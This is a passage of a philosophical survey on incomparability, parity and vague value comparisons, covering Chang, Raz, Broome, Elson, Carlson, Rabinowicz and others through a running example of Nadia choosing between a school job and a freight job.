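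Epistemicism doesn't by itself rule out incomparability, because there could be a range of incomparable jobs with exact but unknowable edges. Some epistemicists argue that this is unlikely. If "good job" has an exact boundary, a laboratory job could fall just above it and a driving job just below. The laboratory job would then be better, because it is good and the driving job isn't, even though they are very different kinds of work and nobody could tell which was better. Any supposed range of incomparability would therefore contain pairs that are ranked. The same reasoning, if it works, counts against parity.

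Many people find it hard to believe that such unknowable boundaries exist. Epistemicists reply that rival theories need boundaries too. For instance, if enough small raises turn a job that is on a par with another into a better one, one of those raises must be the first to do so, and it is just as hard to say which one. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts an exact boundary there, but it does not show that the boundary between better and worse is exact.

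The main objection to attributing every hard comparison to ignorance is that some ties persist when the judge seems to know all the facts. Someone who has just tasted two soups may find that neither tastes better to her, and it is hard to name any fact about the soups that she doesn't know. Chang denies that such cases are due to ignorance. Parfit thought the same about what he called imprecision in value, describing it as "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

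A defender of the ignorance view can answer that someone may know every relevant fact about two options without knowing which is better overall. Similarly, a person can see every coin in two glass jars and still not know which jar holds more money. But she can find out by counting the coins, and nobody has a comparable procedure for two soups. If no procedure could settle the comparison even in principle, nothing the judge says will reveal the hidden ranking to an analyst, so only ignorance that someone could remedy matters for learning utilities.

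### Checking for knowledge that the judge could gain

The most direct check is to give the judge the missing information. Nadia could spend a week at the school and another at the freight company. If she then picks one of the jobs and sticks with it, missing knowledge probably explains at least part of her original tie. If she still can't choose, there may be other relevant facts she hasn't learned. Information can also sway a judge without improving her judgment. A visit to the school on the last day of term might make its holidays seem more attractive, although Nadia already knew how long they were. Providing the same kind of information about both options helps.

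When nobody can obtain the facts, the analyst can stipulate them. Suppose a judge ties the two kidney patients and says she would need to know how long each would live with the transplant. The analyst can ask her to assume that both would live for 15 years, then that A would live for 15 and B for 10, and then the reverse. If she ties them in all three versions, her original tie was not due to ignorance of their survival. If she picks whichever patient would live longer, the result is less informative, because five extra years of life is a large advantage that could break almost any kind of tie.

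Asking again after a delay gives the judge time to think. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 sets of money lotteries five times each, with no feedback. They could avoid or postpone a choice at a small expected cost. By the end, 57.5% were choosing in a way that fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as at the beginning, so people can become more consistent without learning any new facts. But they declined to choose about as rarely at the end as at the start, and mostly when the lotteries were complicated or none was plainly better than the others. This suggests that repetition did little to resolve the comparisons people preferred to avoid. Because all five rounds took place within one experiment, the results are weak evidence about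 what people would do after a delay of weeks.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. Nadia may have worked out which job is better, learned something new, changed her priorities or made a mistake. If she picks the freight job one day and the school job the next, she may be indifferent. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that about half of the people who chose consistently throughout were indifferent between at least two lotteries. They also quote Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that treating every reversal as indifference would probably "make indifference all-pervasive". A repeated tie is no clearer, because the judge may just remember what she said last time.

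Questions about confidence can separate a judge who thinks that neither option is better from one who suspects that one of them is. After each tie, the analyst can ask the judge how likely it is that A is better, that B is better, and that neither is. On the table's figures, Nadia's confidence that the freight job is better should rise from 50% to 68% and then to 83% as the pay increases. If she ranked the original jobs exactly level, it would jump to nearly 100% at the first raise. If she were sure the jobs were incomparable, she would think it unlikely that either was better, both before and after a small raise. But a confident judge can be wrong, and Regan would say that a judge who is sure the jobs are incomparable is mistaken. A middling answer also does not prove that there is a fact to discover, since people may give one when the comparison is vague.

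The analyst can also ask people who have worked both in freight and in schools and who care about pay and holidays roughly as much as Nadia does. If nearly all of them prefer the school job, she would probably prefer it too if she knew what they know. If most of them also report a tie, having their experience is unlikely to break her tie. If half firmly prefer the freight job and half the school job, they probably differ in their priorities or tastes, and their answers do not show which job is better for her.

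People who know more than the judge but share her priorities are hard to find. A transplant surgeon can estimate a patient's survival much better than most people can, but has no special authority on how much the patient's young children should count. Experts can also share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. Even Nadia, after a year at the school, would be an imperfect guide to her present preferences, because the year might have changed what she wants from a job.

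## Deciding whether the options are incomparable or on a par

Nadia could work for months in both jobs, learn everything relevant about them and still call them tied. If she is right that neither is better and that they aren't equally good, the jobs are incommensurable. Raz would also call them incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that many such pairs are still comparable because they are on a par. Other philosophers reject both descriptions and call the comparison vague.

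The distinction matters to Chang because she thinks, as many philosophers do, that a person can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. If Nadia's jobs are incomparable, she cannot justify taking either over the other. Hard comparisons are common, so the same would be true of many decisions about careers and conflicting duties. If the jobs are on a par, a justified choice is possible.

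Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, doubts that parity would help Nadia. If the jobs are on a par, neither is better, so she has no overall reason to take one rather than the other. She may take either job, she doesn't have to take either, and she can't treat them as interchangeable. The same is true if the jobs are incomparable. Chang answers that if the jobs are on a par, Nadia may choose either because of how they compare, whereas if they are incomparable, she may choose either only because there is no comparison to rule one out. Boot's point still holds, because Nadia gets no help in deciding which job to take, though parity could give her a choice that rests on a comparison.

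Chang thinks the dispute may be about more than the meaning of "incomparable". She asks us to imagine someone who recognizes only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. That person has overlooked a way in which things can compare, not just chosen an unusual definition. Chang thinks that people who take "incomparable" to mean "not better, worse or equally good" may have made the same kind of mistake.

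### Raz's case for incomparability

Raz begins with pairs like the careers in law and music. As Boot explains the view, Raz thinks the values in such cases have no common measure, so no fact settles how the options compare overall. He thinks the choice can still be rational. A person can use reason to check that both options are eligible, meaning that each is worth choosing and neither is worse than the other, and then pick one by an act of will. Raz therefore rejects the assumption that a justified choice requires a comparison, which is what makes incomparability look so damaging.

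Raz also argues that some incomparability is part of our relationships. Many people refuse to put a price on companionship, and on Raz's account this refusal is part of what it takes to have companions at all. He thinks someone willing to trade friends for money would not be capable of real friendship. So people who judge friendship and money to be incomparable haven't failed to work out an exchange rate.

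In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with a woman named Eve. She separates two questions: whether a friend, just by being a friend, has to refuse, and whether the friendship and the money are comparable. Even if a friend has to refuse, the two may still be comparable, since someone might refuse because she thinks the friendship is worth far more than the money. A defender of Raz can reply that anyone who puts friendship above a million dollars on a single scale has already begun to price it. But a person can think one thing better than another without thinking that some larger amount of the second would make up for losing the first.

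Suppose a judge leaves blank a question about whether Eve's friendship or a million dollars is worth more, but would turn down any sum to end the friendship. Her choices consistently favor the friendship, and her blank answer is an objection to the question, so the analyst shouldn't record it as a tie. Raz's example of the two careers doesn't have this problem, because comparing a career in law with one in music isn't a betrayal of either.

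### Chang's chaining argument

The small-improvement argument, if it works, shows only that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. To establish parity, Chang must also show that some such options are still comparable. She argues for this using the example of Mozart's and Michelangelo's creativity.

1. Neither artist is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
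2. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is plainly less creative than Mozart. So Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Each differs from the one before by a small amount in a single respect of creativity.
4. If two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
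5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and with the sculptor above that, and so on up to Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. They must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

The argument would be much shorter if comparability were transitive. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Talentlessi with Michelangelo, so Mozart would be comparable with Michelangelo. Chang avoids that assumption because it is controversial, so her argument depends instead on step 4, which she calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe, for example, that a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law could go from comparable to incomparable because one of them changed slightly in one respect.

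Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, and we call one state of affairs better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. We can write each state as a pair of numbers, your well-being first and mine second. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, because you do better in one and I do better in the other. If your well-being in the second state rises by one point, that state becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has turned incomparability into comparability. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where the relevant respects can be balanced against each other.

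Small changes can also add up to a new kind of value. In another of Chang's examples, a legal career's salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter to the comparison apart from the salary itself. Chang replies that this doesn't happen in every series, and she needs only one where it doesn't. She can also improve one career while worsening the other, so that neither has to change as much.

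### Does a small step preserve comparability?

Boot argues that a small step can change what kind of comparison a person has to make. Boot's example uses salary and working environment, but the same point applies to Nadia's jobs. If the freight job paid only $50,000, the school job would offer both more pay and more holiday, so Nadia could see that it was better without weighing one against the other. If the freight job's pay then rose by $100 at a time, it would overtake the school job's at $54,100, and from there on she would have to weigh pay against holiday. Raz and Chang disagree about whether she can, so the easy comparisons at lower pay don't show that the later ones are possible.

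Chang limited the principle to respects that can be balanced because a referee had raised a similar objection. She could also start the series from a freight job that already pays more than the school job but is still plainly worse. Boot replies that if the freight job pays only $100 more, Nadia can ignore the difference, so she still isn't weighing anything. If it pays $2,000 more, Boot argues, she can't ignore the difference, but taking the freight job is no longer clearly irrational.

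The second answer isn't very convincing. Many people would say that eight extra weeks of holiday are plainly better than $2,000, and they can't say this without weighing the two. But being able to weigh a large difference against a small one doesn't guarantee being able to weigh two large ones. Boot quotes Raz's remark that a large amount of one good may be better than a certain amount of another, even if a smaller amount of the first is not comparable with that same amount of the second. Boot adds that, as the freight job's pay rises, Nadia goes from having only one rational choice to being free to take either job. Several philosophers regard that freedom as the sign of incomparability, so anyone who insists that the jobs remain comparable is assuming that those philosophers are wrong.

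Elson (2014) suspects in *Heaps and Chains* that the chain is a *sorites*, an argument that reaches a false conclusion by exploiting a word with no sharp boundary. For example, someone with £1 isn't rich, and if someone isn't rich, giving her another £1 doesn't make her rich. Applied often enough, the second claim implies that someone with a million pounds isn't rich. That claim is tempting because "rich" is vague. "Comparable with Mozart" may be vague too, and if so, we would be tempted to accept that one small step never ends comparability, whether or not it was true.

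Chang anticipated this worry and gave several replies. Some arguments of this form are sound, such as the proof that every number you can reach by repeatedly adding 1 to 0 is a natural number. Unlike "bald" and other typical vague words, "comparable" doesn't seem to come in degrees, although Chang isn't sure that this settles the matter. Her main reply is that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of one artist being more creative than another.

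Elson grants the main reply for the sake of argument but says it misses the danger. Someone who sides with Raz can hold that Mozart and Michelangelo are clearly incomparable, just as a billionaire is clearly rich. The borderline cases are sculptors lower in the series, where it is unclear whether they are incomparable with Mozart or merely worse. The edge of the incomparable range must be vague or sharp. If it is vague, the chain looks like the argument about being rich. If it is sharp, one small step does end comparability, and step 4 is false. Chang would then need another argument for step 4, and that argument would refute Raz's side without the chain.

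Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is unreal, or even that Chang's chain is definitely a sorites. Millionaires are obviously rich, so we know that the argument about being rich fails. But it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, so we have no independent proof that the chain fails.

In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Andersson objects that step 4 may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost anything can be made worse in small steps until it is plainly inferior to whatever we are comparing it with, so if small steps always preserve comparability, almost everything is comparable with almost everything else. Chang can reply that she allows for respects that can't be balanced. But Raz's supporters will say that pay and holiday, or the creative gifts of a composer and a sculptor, are such respects. Chang says only that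 we have to examine hard cases one at a time, so the chain gives Raz's supporters no reason to change their minds about the cases they care about most.

### What kind of relation parity would be

Even if the chain worked, it would show only that a fourth relation exists, not what it is. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, discusses Chang's early explanation, which describes comparisons as differences in value. If two things are equally good, the difference between them is zero. If one is better, the difference has some size and favors that one. If they are on a par, the difference has some size but favors neither. Chang compares this to the distance between London and Glasgow, which has a size, 345 miles by air, but no direction.

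Carlson finds the analogy seriously flawed. Distance belongs to a pair of cities, so London can't have more distance than Glasgow, but each item has a value of its own. In ordinary cases, a difference has a direction even when we ignore it. If two ovens differ in price by $50, one costs $50 more. It is hard to see how two things could differ in value without one being better.

#### Parity is not a small difference

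Two options can be on a par in Chang's sense without being close in value. In the passage that Carlson quotes, Chang says that differences favoring neither item "can be lesser or greater". An option that is better by a tiny amount is still better, so the two are not on a par. It is easy to think otherwise because "on a par" often means "about equally good" in everyday English. McElfresh and colleagues, for instance, cite Chang when they discuss judges who decline to choose because the difference between two options is small.

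Parity is easy to mistake for a small difference, because options on a par can't be too far apart in value. Carlson argues that anything much better than one of them must be better than the other. An analyst who makes this mistake will fit a threshold model and give the two options nearly the same number, even though Nadia's two-sided tie has already ruled out a single threshold.

#### Parfit's and Griffin's rough equality

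Parfit thought that comparisons of value could be imprecise. As Chang describes this view, there are six relations: two things can be precisely or roughly equally good, and one can be precisely or roughly better or worse than the other. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, might be roughly equally good. For Parfit, this can be true even when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, whereas in the everyday sense of "roughly equal" one of them might be slightly better.

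Chang sees this as a looser version of the three familiar relations, whereas she wants to add a fourth. The practical advice also differs. According to Chang, Parfit would have us treat imprecisely equal options as we treat incomparable ones, while Griffin, who also wrote about rough equality, would have us treat them as equally good. On Griffin's advice, Nadia could toss a coin between the school job and the $62,000 freight job and be no worse off. But the same advice applies to the $62,600 freight job, which she prefers to the $62,000 one.

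#### Gert's ranges and the three juices

Joshua Gert proposed giving each item a range of numbers that represents how strongly a rational person may prefer it. If two ranges overlap, a person may rationally choose either item. Otherwise the item with the higher range is better, as in Fishburn's interval orders, so the proposal can't represent Nadia's two-sided tie either.

Chang then looks for a better rule for comparing ranges and finds that, under some plausible assumptions, only one rule allows for parity. Under this rule, an item is better if both the top and the bottom of its range are at least as high as the other's and the ranges aren't identical. Items with identical ranges are equally good. Two items are on a par when one's range lies strictly inside the other's.

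Chang argues that this rule fails as well. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are all on a par in taste. Their ranges must then fit inside one another, for example:

| Juice | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 9 |
| Orange | 2 | 8 |
| Pineapple | 3 | 7 |

A mixture of apple and pineapple might well taste better than either juice alone without tasting better than orange, which is a rather different drink. But if the mixture is better than pineapple, its range starts at 3 or above, and if it is better than apple, its range ends at 9 or above. By the rule, it is then also better than orange. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because one of the three juices' ranges will always lie between the other two. So if each of the three two-juice mixtures can be better than both its ingredients but not better than the remaining juice, no set of ranges can represent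 these comparisons.

In *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement* (2015), Gert accepts that the original model had serious formal problems and offers an improved one. Gert no longer presents the proposal as a rival to Chang's and regards the two views, along with Rabinowicz's, as supporting each other.

#### Rabinowicz's permissible preferences

Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea that more than one preference may be permissible, but drops the ranges. He takes preferring to be a disposition to choose, and defines each value relation by the attitudes a person may have toward the two items. She may prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled disposition to choose, which he calls a gap. When she has a gap, she sees reasons on both sides and can't balance them, although she may still pick one if she has to.

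| Relation | Which attitudes are permissible |
|---|---|
| The first item is better | Only preferring the first |
| Equally good | Only indifference |
| On a par | Preferring the first and preferring the second, perhaps others too |
| Incomparable | Only a gap |

At least one of the four attitudes must be permissible, and any combination of them might be, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Parity covers the four in which both preferences are permissible, since indifference and a gap may each be permissible or not.

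The figures that earlier illustrated a vague comparison can also illustrate parity. Suppose Nadia may reasonably value a week's holiday at anything from $800 to $1,200. She may reasonably prefer either job, so the jobs are on a par, and they stay on a par if the freight job's pay rises by $600. On Rabinowicz's account, it is simply false that either job is better, because she isn't required to prefer either one.

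Rabinowicz isn't sure that any two items of the same kind are incomparable in his sense. His best candidate comes from *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must decide which of her children to save. Perhaps she ought neither to prefer saving one child nor to be indifferent. Nadia's choice is nothing like this. Nor is Raz's choice between careers in music and law, because it is surely permissible to prefer either. Rabinowicz's definitions would therefore count Raz's example of incomparability as a case of parity. Raz and Chang may disagree partly because they require different things of a comparison.

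#### Carlson's definition from "better than"

Carlson tries to define parity without mentioning attitudes. Option A is *almost better* than option B if A isn't better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B, or everything worse than B is also worse than A. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and there is a third option, C, that meets one of two conditions. Either C is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or C is worse than one of them and the other is almost better than C.

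Suppose, for example, that a freight job at $63,700 is not better than the school job, but that anything better than that freight job is. The $63,700 job is then almost better than the school job and clearly better than the $62,000 freight job, so the $62,000 freight job and the school job are on a par. The states (10, 9) and (9, 10) are not on a par, as long as well-being has no upper or lower limit, because no increase in one person's well-being alone makes either state almost better than the other.

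The definition makes parity much less mysterious, but it doesn't show that parity exists, and Carlson doesn't claim that it does. Even as a definition, it depends on Chang's chaining argument to show that all the pairs it picks out are comparable. Someone who rejects step 4 can accept that Carlson has described a real pattern but say that it is a pattern among incomparable things.

*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) puts more weight on the separate respects in which things have value. It represents an item as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each respect, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. It counts two items as on a par when each is better in some respects. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. A freight job that paid $1 more than the school job but had eight weeks less holiday would be on a par with it, though nearly everyone would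 call the school job better. So would (10, 9) and (9, 10), which Chang used as an example of incomparability. To distinguish parity from incomparability, a list of scores needs some account of whether the respects can be balanced.

### Could a judge's answer settle it?

If the analyst asked Nadia whether the two jobs are comparable, her answer would be hard to interpret. People say "there's no comparison" when one thing is much better than another, and "you can't compare them" when they only mean that comparing is difficult.

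A larger improvement is more informative, but mainly when it fails to break the tie. Nadia chose the freight job when its pay reached $63,800, which suggests that she can trade pay against holiday. Chang's principle applies to such cases, so her choice is consistent with parity. It is also consistent with Raz's view, because he accepts that enough of one good can outweigh another even when a smaller amount is not comparable with it. Suppose instead that no raise, however large, broke the tie, although Nadia still preferred each raise to the last. She would then seem unable to balance pay against holiday at all, and even Chang's argument would allow for incomparability.

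The analyst could also ask whether a reasonable person might prefer the freight job, and whether one might prefer the school job. If Nadia says yes to both, she has described parity as Rabinowicz defines it. If she says nobody should prefer either job or be indifferent between them, she has described incomparability in his sense. These are probably the most useful questions, since they separate an ordinary hard choice from a tragic one. But Raz could also answer yes to both, because he thinks a person may choose either of two incomparable careers.

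Another possible test follows from Chang's claim that incomparable things have no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. If differences between options on a par vary in size, judges might be able to say that one tied pair is further apart in value than another. Consistent answers from many judges would be only weak evidence for parity, because judges could easily report how unlike the options are instead of how far apart they are in value. For example, a job in a school and a job on an oil rig are less alike than two jobs in schools, but not necessarily further apart in value.

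The best case for parity may therefore be what it explains. In population ethics, some philosophers argue by small steps that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Each step lowers the quality of life slightly and adds a great many people. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, holds that parity explains what goes wrong in such arguments while still allowing large gains in quantity to make up for small losses in quality. Raz's view avoids a fourth relation whose nature is still in dispute, and it fits the experience of running out of reasons and just deciding.

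An analyst who wants to learn Nadia's utilities can usually leave open whether the jobs are incomparable or on a par, because a set of utility functions, some giving one job the higher value and some the other, can represent her answers in either case.

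## Considering that the comparison is vague

Raz and Chang disagree about whether Nadia's two jobs are comparable, but both can say that neither job is better. Many philosophers think we can't say even that, because the comparison is vague. In their view, "better job" isn't exact enough to make it either true or false that the freight job is better.

### How "better" can be vague

"Bald" has borderline cases because its meaning doesn't specify how many hairs are too many for someone to count as bald. "Balder" has borderline cases too. Elson imagines Hank, whose few thin hairs are spread all over his head, and Henry, who has more and thicker hairs but only in a ring around his scalp. Which man is balder depends on how much weight number, thickness and distribution each get, and the meaning of "balder" doesn't specify exact weights.

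A comparison can be vague even when only one factor matters. Suppose we compare two countries by their number of men of military age. A man of 50 clearly qualifies, but a man of 57 is a borderline case. One country has 20,000 more men aged 57, the other has 10,000 more men aged 50, and their populations otherwise match. It is then unsettled which country has more men of military age.

"Better job" is vague in the same way as "balder". If a week's holiday is worth between $800 and $1,200 to Nadia, but no exact amount, as in the earlier example, then her $54,000 school job, with its eight extra weeks of holiday, is as good as a freight job that pays somewhere between $60,400 and $63,600.

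Philosophers call each acceptable way of making a word exact a *sharpening*. On a standard theory of vagueness, which Kit Fine developed, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. The school job is better on every sharpening if the freight job pays less than $60,400, and the freight job is better on every sharpening if it pays more than $63,600. At salaries in between, which job is better depends on the sharpening. But one of the three ordinary relations holds on each sharpening, so it is true that one of the three holds.

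This also explains why Nadia's tie persists under the two-sided improvement test. A $600 raise takes the freight job to $62,600, still inside the range. A $600 raise for the school job moves the range up to $61,000–$64,200, which still includes the freight job's original $62,000. Yet every sharpening ranks each job higher with the raise than without it.

Elson adds that vagueness explains which options people find hard to compare. The exchange rate matters only when each option is better in some respect, and even then one option can be better at every plausible rate. If Katie's trip to see polar bears cost just 5 kronor more than the beach holiday and was far better in every other way, she would have no trouble choosing. Very different options should rarely be exactly equal, because they would have to be equal on every sharpening.

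### Broome's collapsing argument

Someone could accept that "better" is vague and still hold that some options really are incommensurable, as Raz does. John Broome argues that this combination is impossible. His argument relies on the *collapsing principle*, which he applies to every comparative, including "better":

If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

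The principle rules out one-sided vagueness, where one option is definitely not worse than the other but whether it is better is unsettled. It doesn't affect the vague comparison between Nadia's jobs, because for each job, the claim that it is better than the other isn't false.

Elson sets out Broome's argument with jobs in philosophy and banking, but it works equally well with Nadia's. Suppose a range of freight jobs is incommensurable with the school job, and the range has a vague upper edge. Say a freight job paying $63,000 is clearly inside the range and one paying $63,600 is on that edge.

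1. Since the $63,000 job is incommensurable with the school job, it is false that the school job is better than the $63,000 job.
2. The $63,600 job is better than the $63,000 job, so it is also false that the school job is better than the $63,600 job.
3. Since the $63,600 job is on the edge, it is unsettled whether it is still incommensurable with the school job or already better. So it is not false that it is better.
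4. By the collapsing principle, steps 2 and 3 imply that the $63,600 job is better than the school job.
5. But then it is not unsettled whether the $63,600 job is better, which contradicts step 3.

The same contradiction arises for any other job on the edge. So either the range has an exact edge, where one more dollar turns an incommensurable job into a better one, or there is no such range. Broome finds an exact edge very implausible and concludes that the comparison is vague rather than incommensurable.

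#### Counterexamples to the principle

In *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, Carlson (2004) calls the collapsing principle dubious. In Carlson's counterexample, Alf and Beth are equal in everything that undoubtedly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has greater rhetorical skill. It is false that Beth is the better philosopher. Whether Alf is better depends on whether rhetorical skill counts, and there may be no definite answer. But the collapsing principle implies that Alf is better.

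The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Elson and Gustafsson with counterexamples to the collapsing principle. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) gives another. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue can't weigh less than the old bronze alone, or more than the old bronze and the crown together. If we applied the principle twice, we would have to conclude that the statue weighs more than the old bronze but less than the old bronze and the crown together. Only some of the crown would then belong to the statue, which is absurd.

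Constantinescu has defended the principle or a version of it, as have Andersson and Herlitz. According to Elson, its defenders either reject the supposed counterexamples or restrict the principle so that it doesn't cover them. A restriction might exclude the statue case, where the vagueness is in what belongs to the statue and not in the word "heavier". The case of Alf and Beth is harder to exclude because the vagueness is in "better philosopher". Broome defends the principle by claiming that it would be wrong to hire Beth instead of Alf. But that could be true even if Alf isn't definitely better, since he has a skill that may count and Beth has no advantage to offset it.

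Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that Broome's argument needs a series of steadily better jobs, which isn't always available because a small change can introduce a new consideration or make the job as a whole worse. This objection may protect some cases of incommensurability, but probably not Nadia's, because her freight job can improve a dollar at a time. The counterexamples are more damaging, and Carlson's seems to describe only an ordinary kind of uncertainty about what counts.

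### Doing without a new relation

Elson thinks Broome's conclusion is probably right but gives up the collapsing principle and argues from economy instead. Andersson makes a similar argument. We already need vagueness to make sense of words like "bald" and "rich", and words for values are vague as a result. For example, giving £5 a month to charity is stingy for a rich person but not for a poor one. If a merchant is a borderline case of "rich" and gives £5 a month, she must be a borderline case of "stingy" too.

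If value words are vague, some comparisons of value will also be vague, and slightly improving one option won't break their ties. Elson asks why we should then believe in incomparability or parity too. Someone could answer that both vagueness and incommensurability occur but we can't tell them apart. Elson sees no evidence that could support this answer, although it would be equally hard to refute.

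The argument makes vagueness the default explanation, and Elson claims no more than that. A feature of hard comparisons that vagueness doesn't explain would be a reason to look further, and Chang claims to have found such a feature.

### What a stipulation leaves open

Chang imagines a game in which Jack has to sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack might as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree, because each has drawn an arbitrary line. But Chang thinks that if they give different answers when asked whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, they have something to argue about.

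Suppose a teacher can't decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. She can arbitrarily declare that Timmy's is more beautiful than Tommy's, but how they compare is still an open question. Chang calls what remains after such an answer *resolutional remainder*. Some defenders of vagueness suggest that these questions seem open only because the choice is important or makes us anxious. Chang replies that little depends on the finger paintings and that the teacher may feel no unease. Chang thinks the paintings are on a par and that declaring one more beautiful doesn't change that, so the question stays open.

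Elson answers that if Jack and Jill both accept that neither artist was more creative, Jack can't also have reasons of creativity for choosing Mozart, because such reasons would make Mozart more creative. This seems right, but Jack and Jill could still argue about whether to accept that neither was more creative.

Elson also thinks baldness and creativity differ too much for a fair test, and proposes a closer pair of cases. Two applicants are competing for a university's last place. One has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the admissions officers must admit the better applicant. In the other, they must admit the one with higher scores unless that applicant has volunteered "substantially fewer" hours, and it is vague whether the difference is substantial. Elson thinks the officers may choose arbitrarily in both versions, so hard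 comparisons and vague ones should be treated the same way.

Chang could agree that they may choose arbitrarily, since the objection is about whether choosing answers the question. Admitting one applicant doesn't seem to settle who was better. But a stipulation probably doesn't settle Herbert's case either. If Jack declares that anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs is bald, he gives "bald" a new, exact meaning, and whether Herbert is bald in the ordinary sense remains unsettled. Chang allows that the concept behind a word may change when someone settles a case like this. So the only difference may be that nobody minds replacing the ordinary meaning of "bald", while Nadia cares which job is better in the ordinary sense.

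Dorr and colleagues also doubt that hard comparisons feel different from vague ones. They describe two series of careers, in music and law for example, that rise together from poor to excellent. Someone who finds neighboring careers in the two series impossible to rank will also resist saying that one is good and the other isn't. But if no neighboring pair differed in this way, a poor career at the bottom would be good whenever an excellent one at the top was. This is the familiar puzzle about vague words, and Dorr and colleagues see no difference in kind between the judgments that lead to it and the judgment that neither career is better.

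Chang's other objection concerns a series of choices. Suppose Nadia takes the school job instead of the freight job at $62,600, and later leaves it for the freight job at $62,000. She now earns $600 less than she could have in the same job. No sharpening ranks the school job above the first freight job and below the second, so if the comparison is vague, Nadia has made a mistake somewhere. Chang thinks she need not have made one, because hard choices are points at which people may change direction, even if they lose something by it. In earlier work that Elson quotes, however, Chang held that choosing one of two options on a par can rule out later choices of this kind. Elson admits to having no convincing theory of such series either, so these cases don't clearly favor one side.

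### Does language rank every pair?

Dorr and colleagues defend a more general claim, which they call Comparability: if each of two things is assessable as good, one of them is at least as good as the other. They make the same claim about "funny", "healthy" and every other word that comes in degrees. Their evidence is that certain inferences strike speakers as obviously valid:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better.
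- Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so Kyle's is at least as good.

If the two papers could be incommensurable, both inferences could have a true premise and a false conclusion. Other relations don't support inferences like these. If my carburetor isn't part of your computer, it doesn't follow that your computer is part of my carburetor.

Dorr and colleagues conclude that speakers who compare two papers don't take it for granted that the papers are comparable. An opponent might say that they do, and that this is why the inferences seem valid. But what a speaker takes for granted is usually still implied when the claim comes after "even if". For instance, "even if Sue stops smoking" implies that Sue smokes now. A teacher, however, can say that Taylor won't get an A even if her paper is better than Kyle's, without assuming that the two papers are comparable.

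They also argue from the rule that a good thing is better than one that isn't good. Suppose the freight job is good at $62,600 but not quite good at $62,000. If the school job is good, it is better than the freight job at $62,000. If it isn't good, the freight job at $62,600 is better. So the school job can't be incommensurable with both, even if it is vague whether the school job is good. Someone could reply that incommensurable jobs never lie on opposite sides of the line between good and not good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and so on, and each new line leaves less room for incommensurability.

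On this view, when Nadia says that neither job is better and they aren't equally good, she is speaking like someone who says that a man is neither bald nor not bald. She means that neither job is *definitely* better and that they are not *definitely* equally good. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to draw conclusions about preference, choice and credence (how confident someone is that a claim is true). If "prefers" follows the same rule, a judge's preferences may be complete even when it is vague what they are.

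Gustafsson rejects the rule about good things because, given some other assumptions about value, it conflicts with incomparability. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) also reply to the arguments based on this rule and defend the possibility of incomparability. Chang thinks we took the assumption that there are only three relations from measures such as length and weight, without examining it. If so, speakers may trust these inferences because they work in the comparisons people usually make.

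Dorr and colleagues answer that many generalizations hold in most cases without seeming valid. Most food isn't pecan pie, but nobody thinks that being food rules out being pecan pie. This is a good reply, and believers in incommensurability still have to explain why these inferences seem valid. But the inferences are better evidence about what "better" means than about whether Nadia's reasons favor one job. It is also hard to believe that there is always a correct way to weigh pay against holidays. Dorr and colleagues think this is no harder to believe than the claim that one cent can turn a career that isn't good into a good one.

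They also point out that people often use "equally good" loosely. A hiring committee chair who says two candidates have equally good CVs doesn't mean that teaching one more class would have put either ahead. A judge who chooses an answer labeled "equally good" may also be using the phrase loosely, so the label alone doesn't establish exact equality.

### Repeated answers and disagreement

If a comparison is vague, a judge's answer can change from day to day even though she has learned nothing and her priorities are the same. Nadia should consistently choose the school job when the freight job pays $58,000 and the freight job when it pays $66,000, and perhaps waver in between. There should be no exact salary at which she starts to waver. But a judge who can't detect small differences or who lacks knowledge may waver in a similar way, so wavering alone doesn't show that a comparison is vague.

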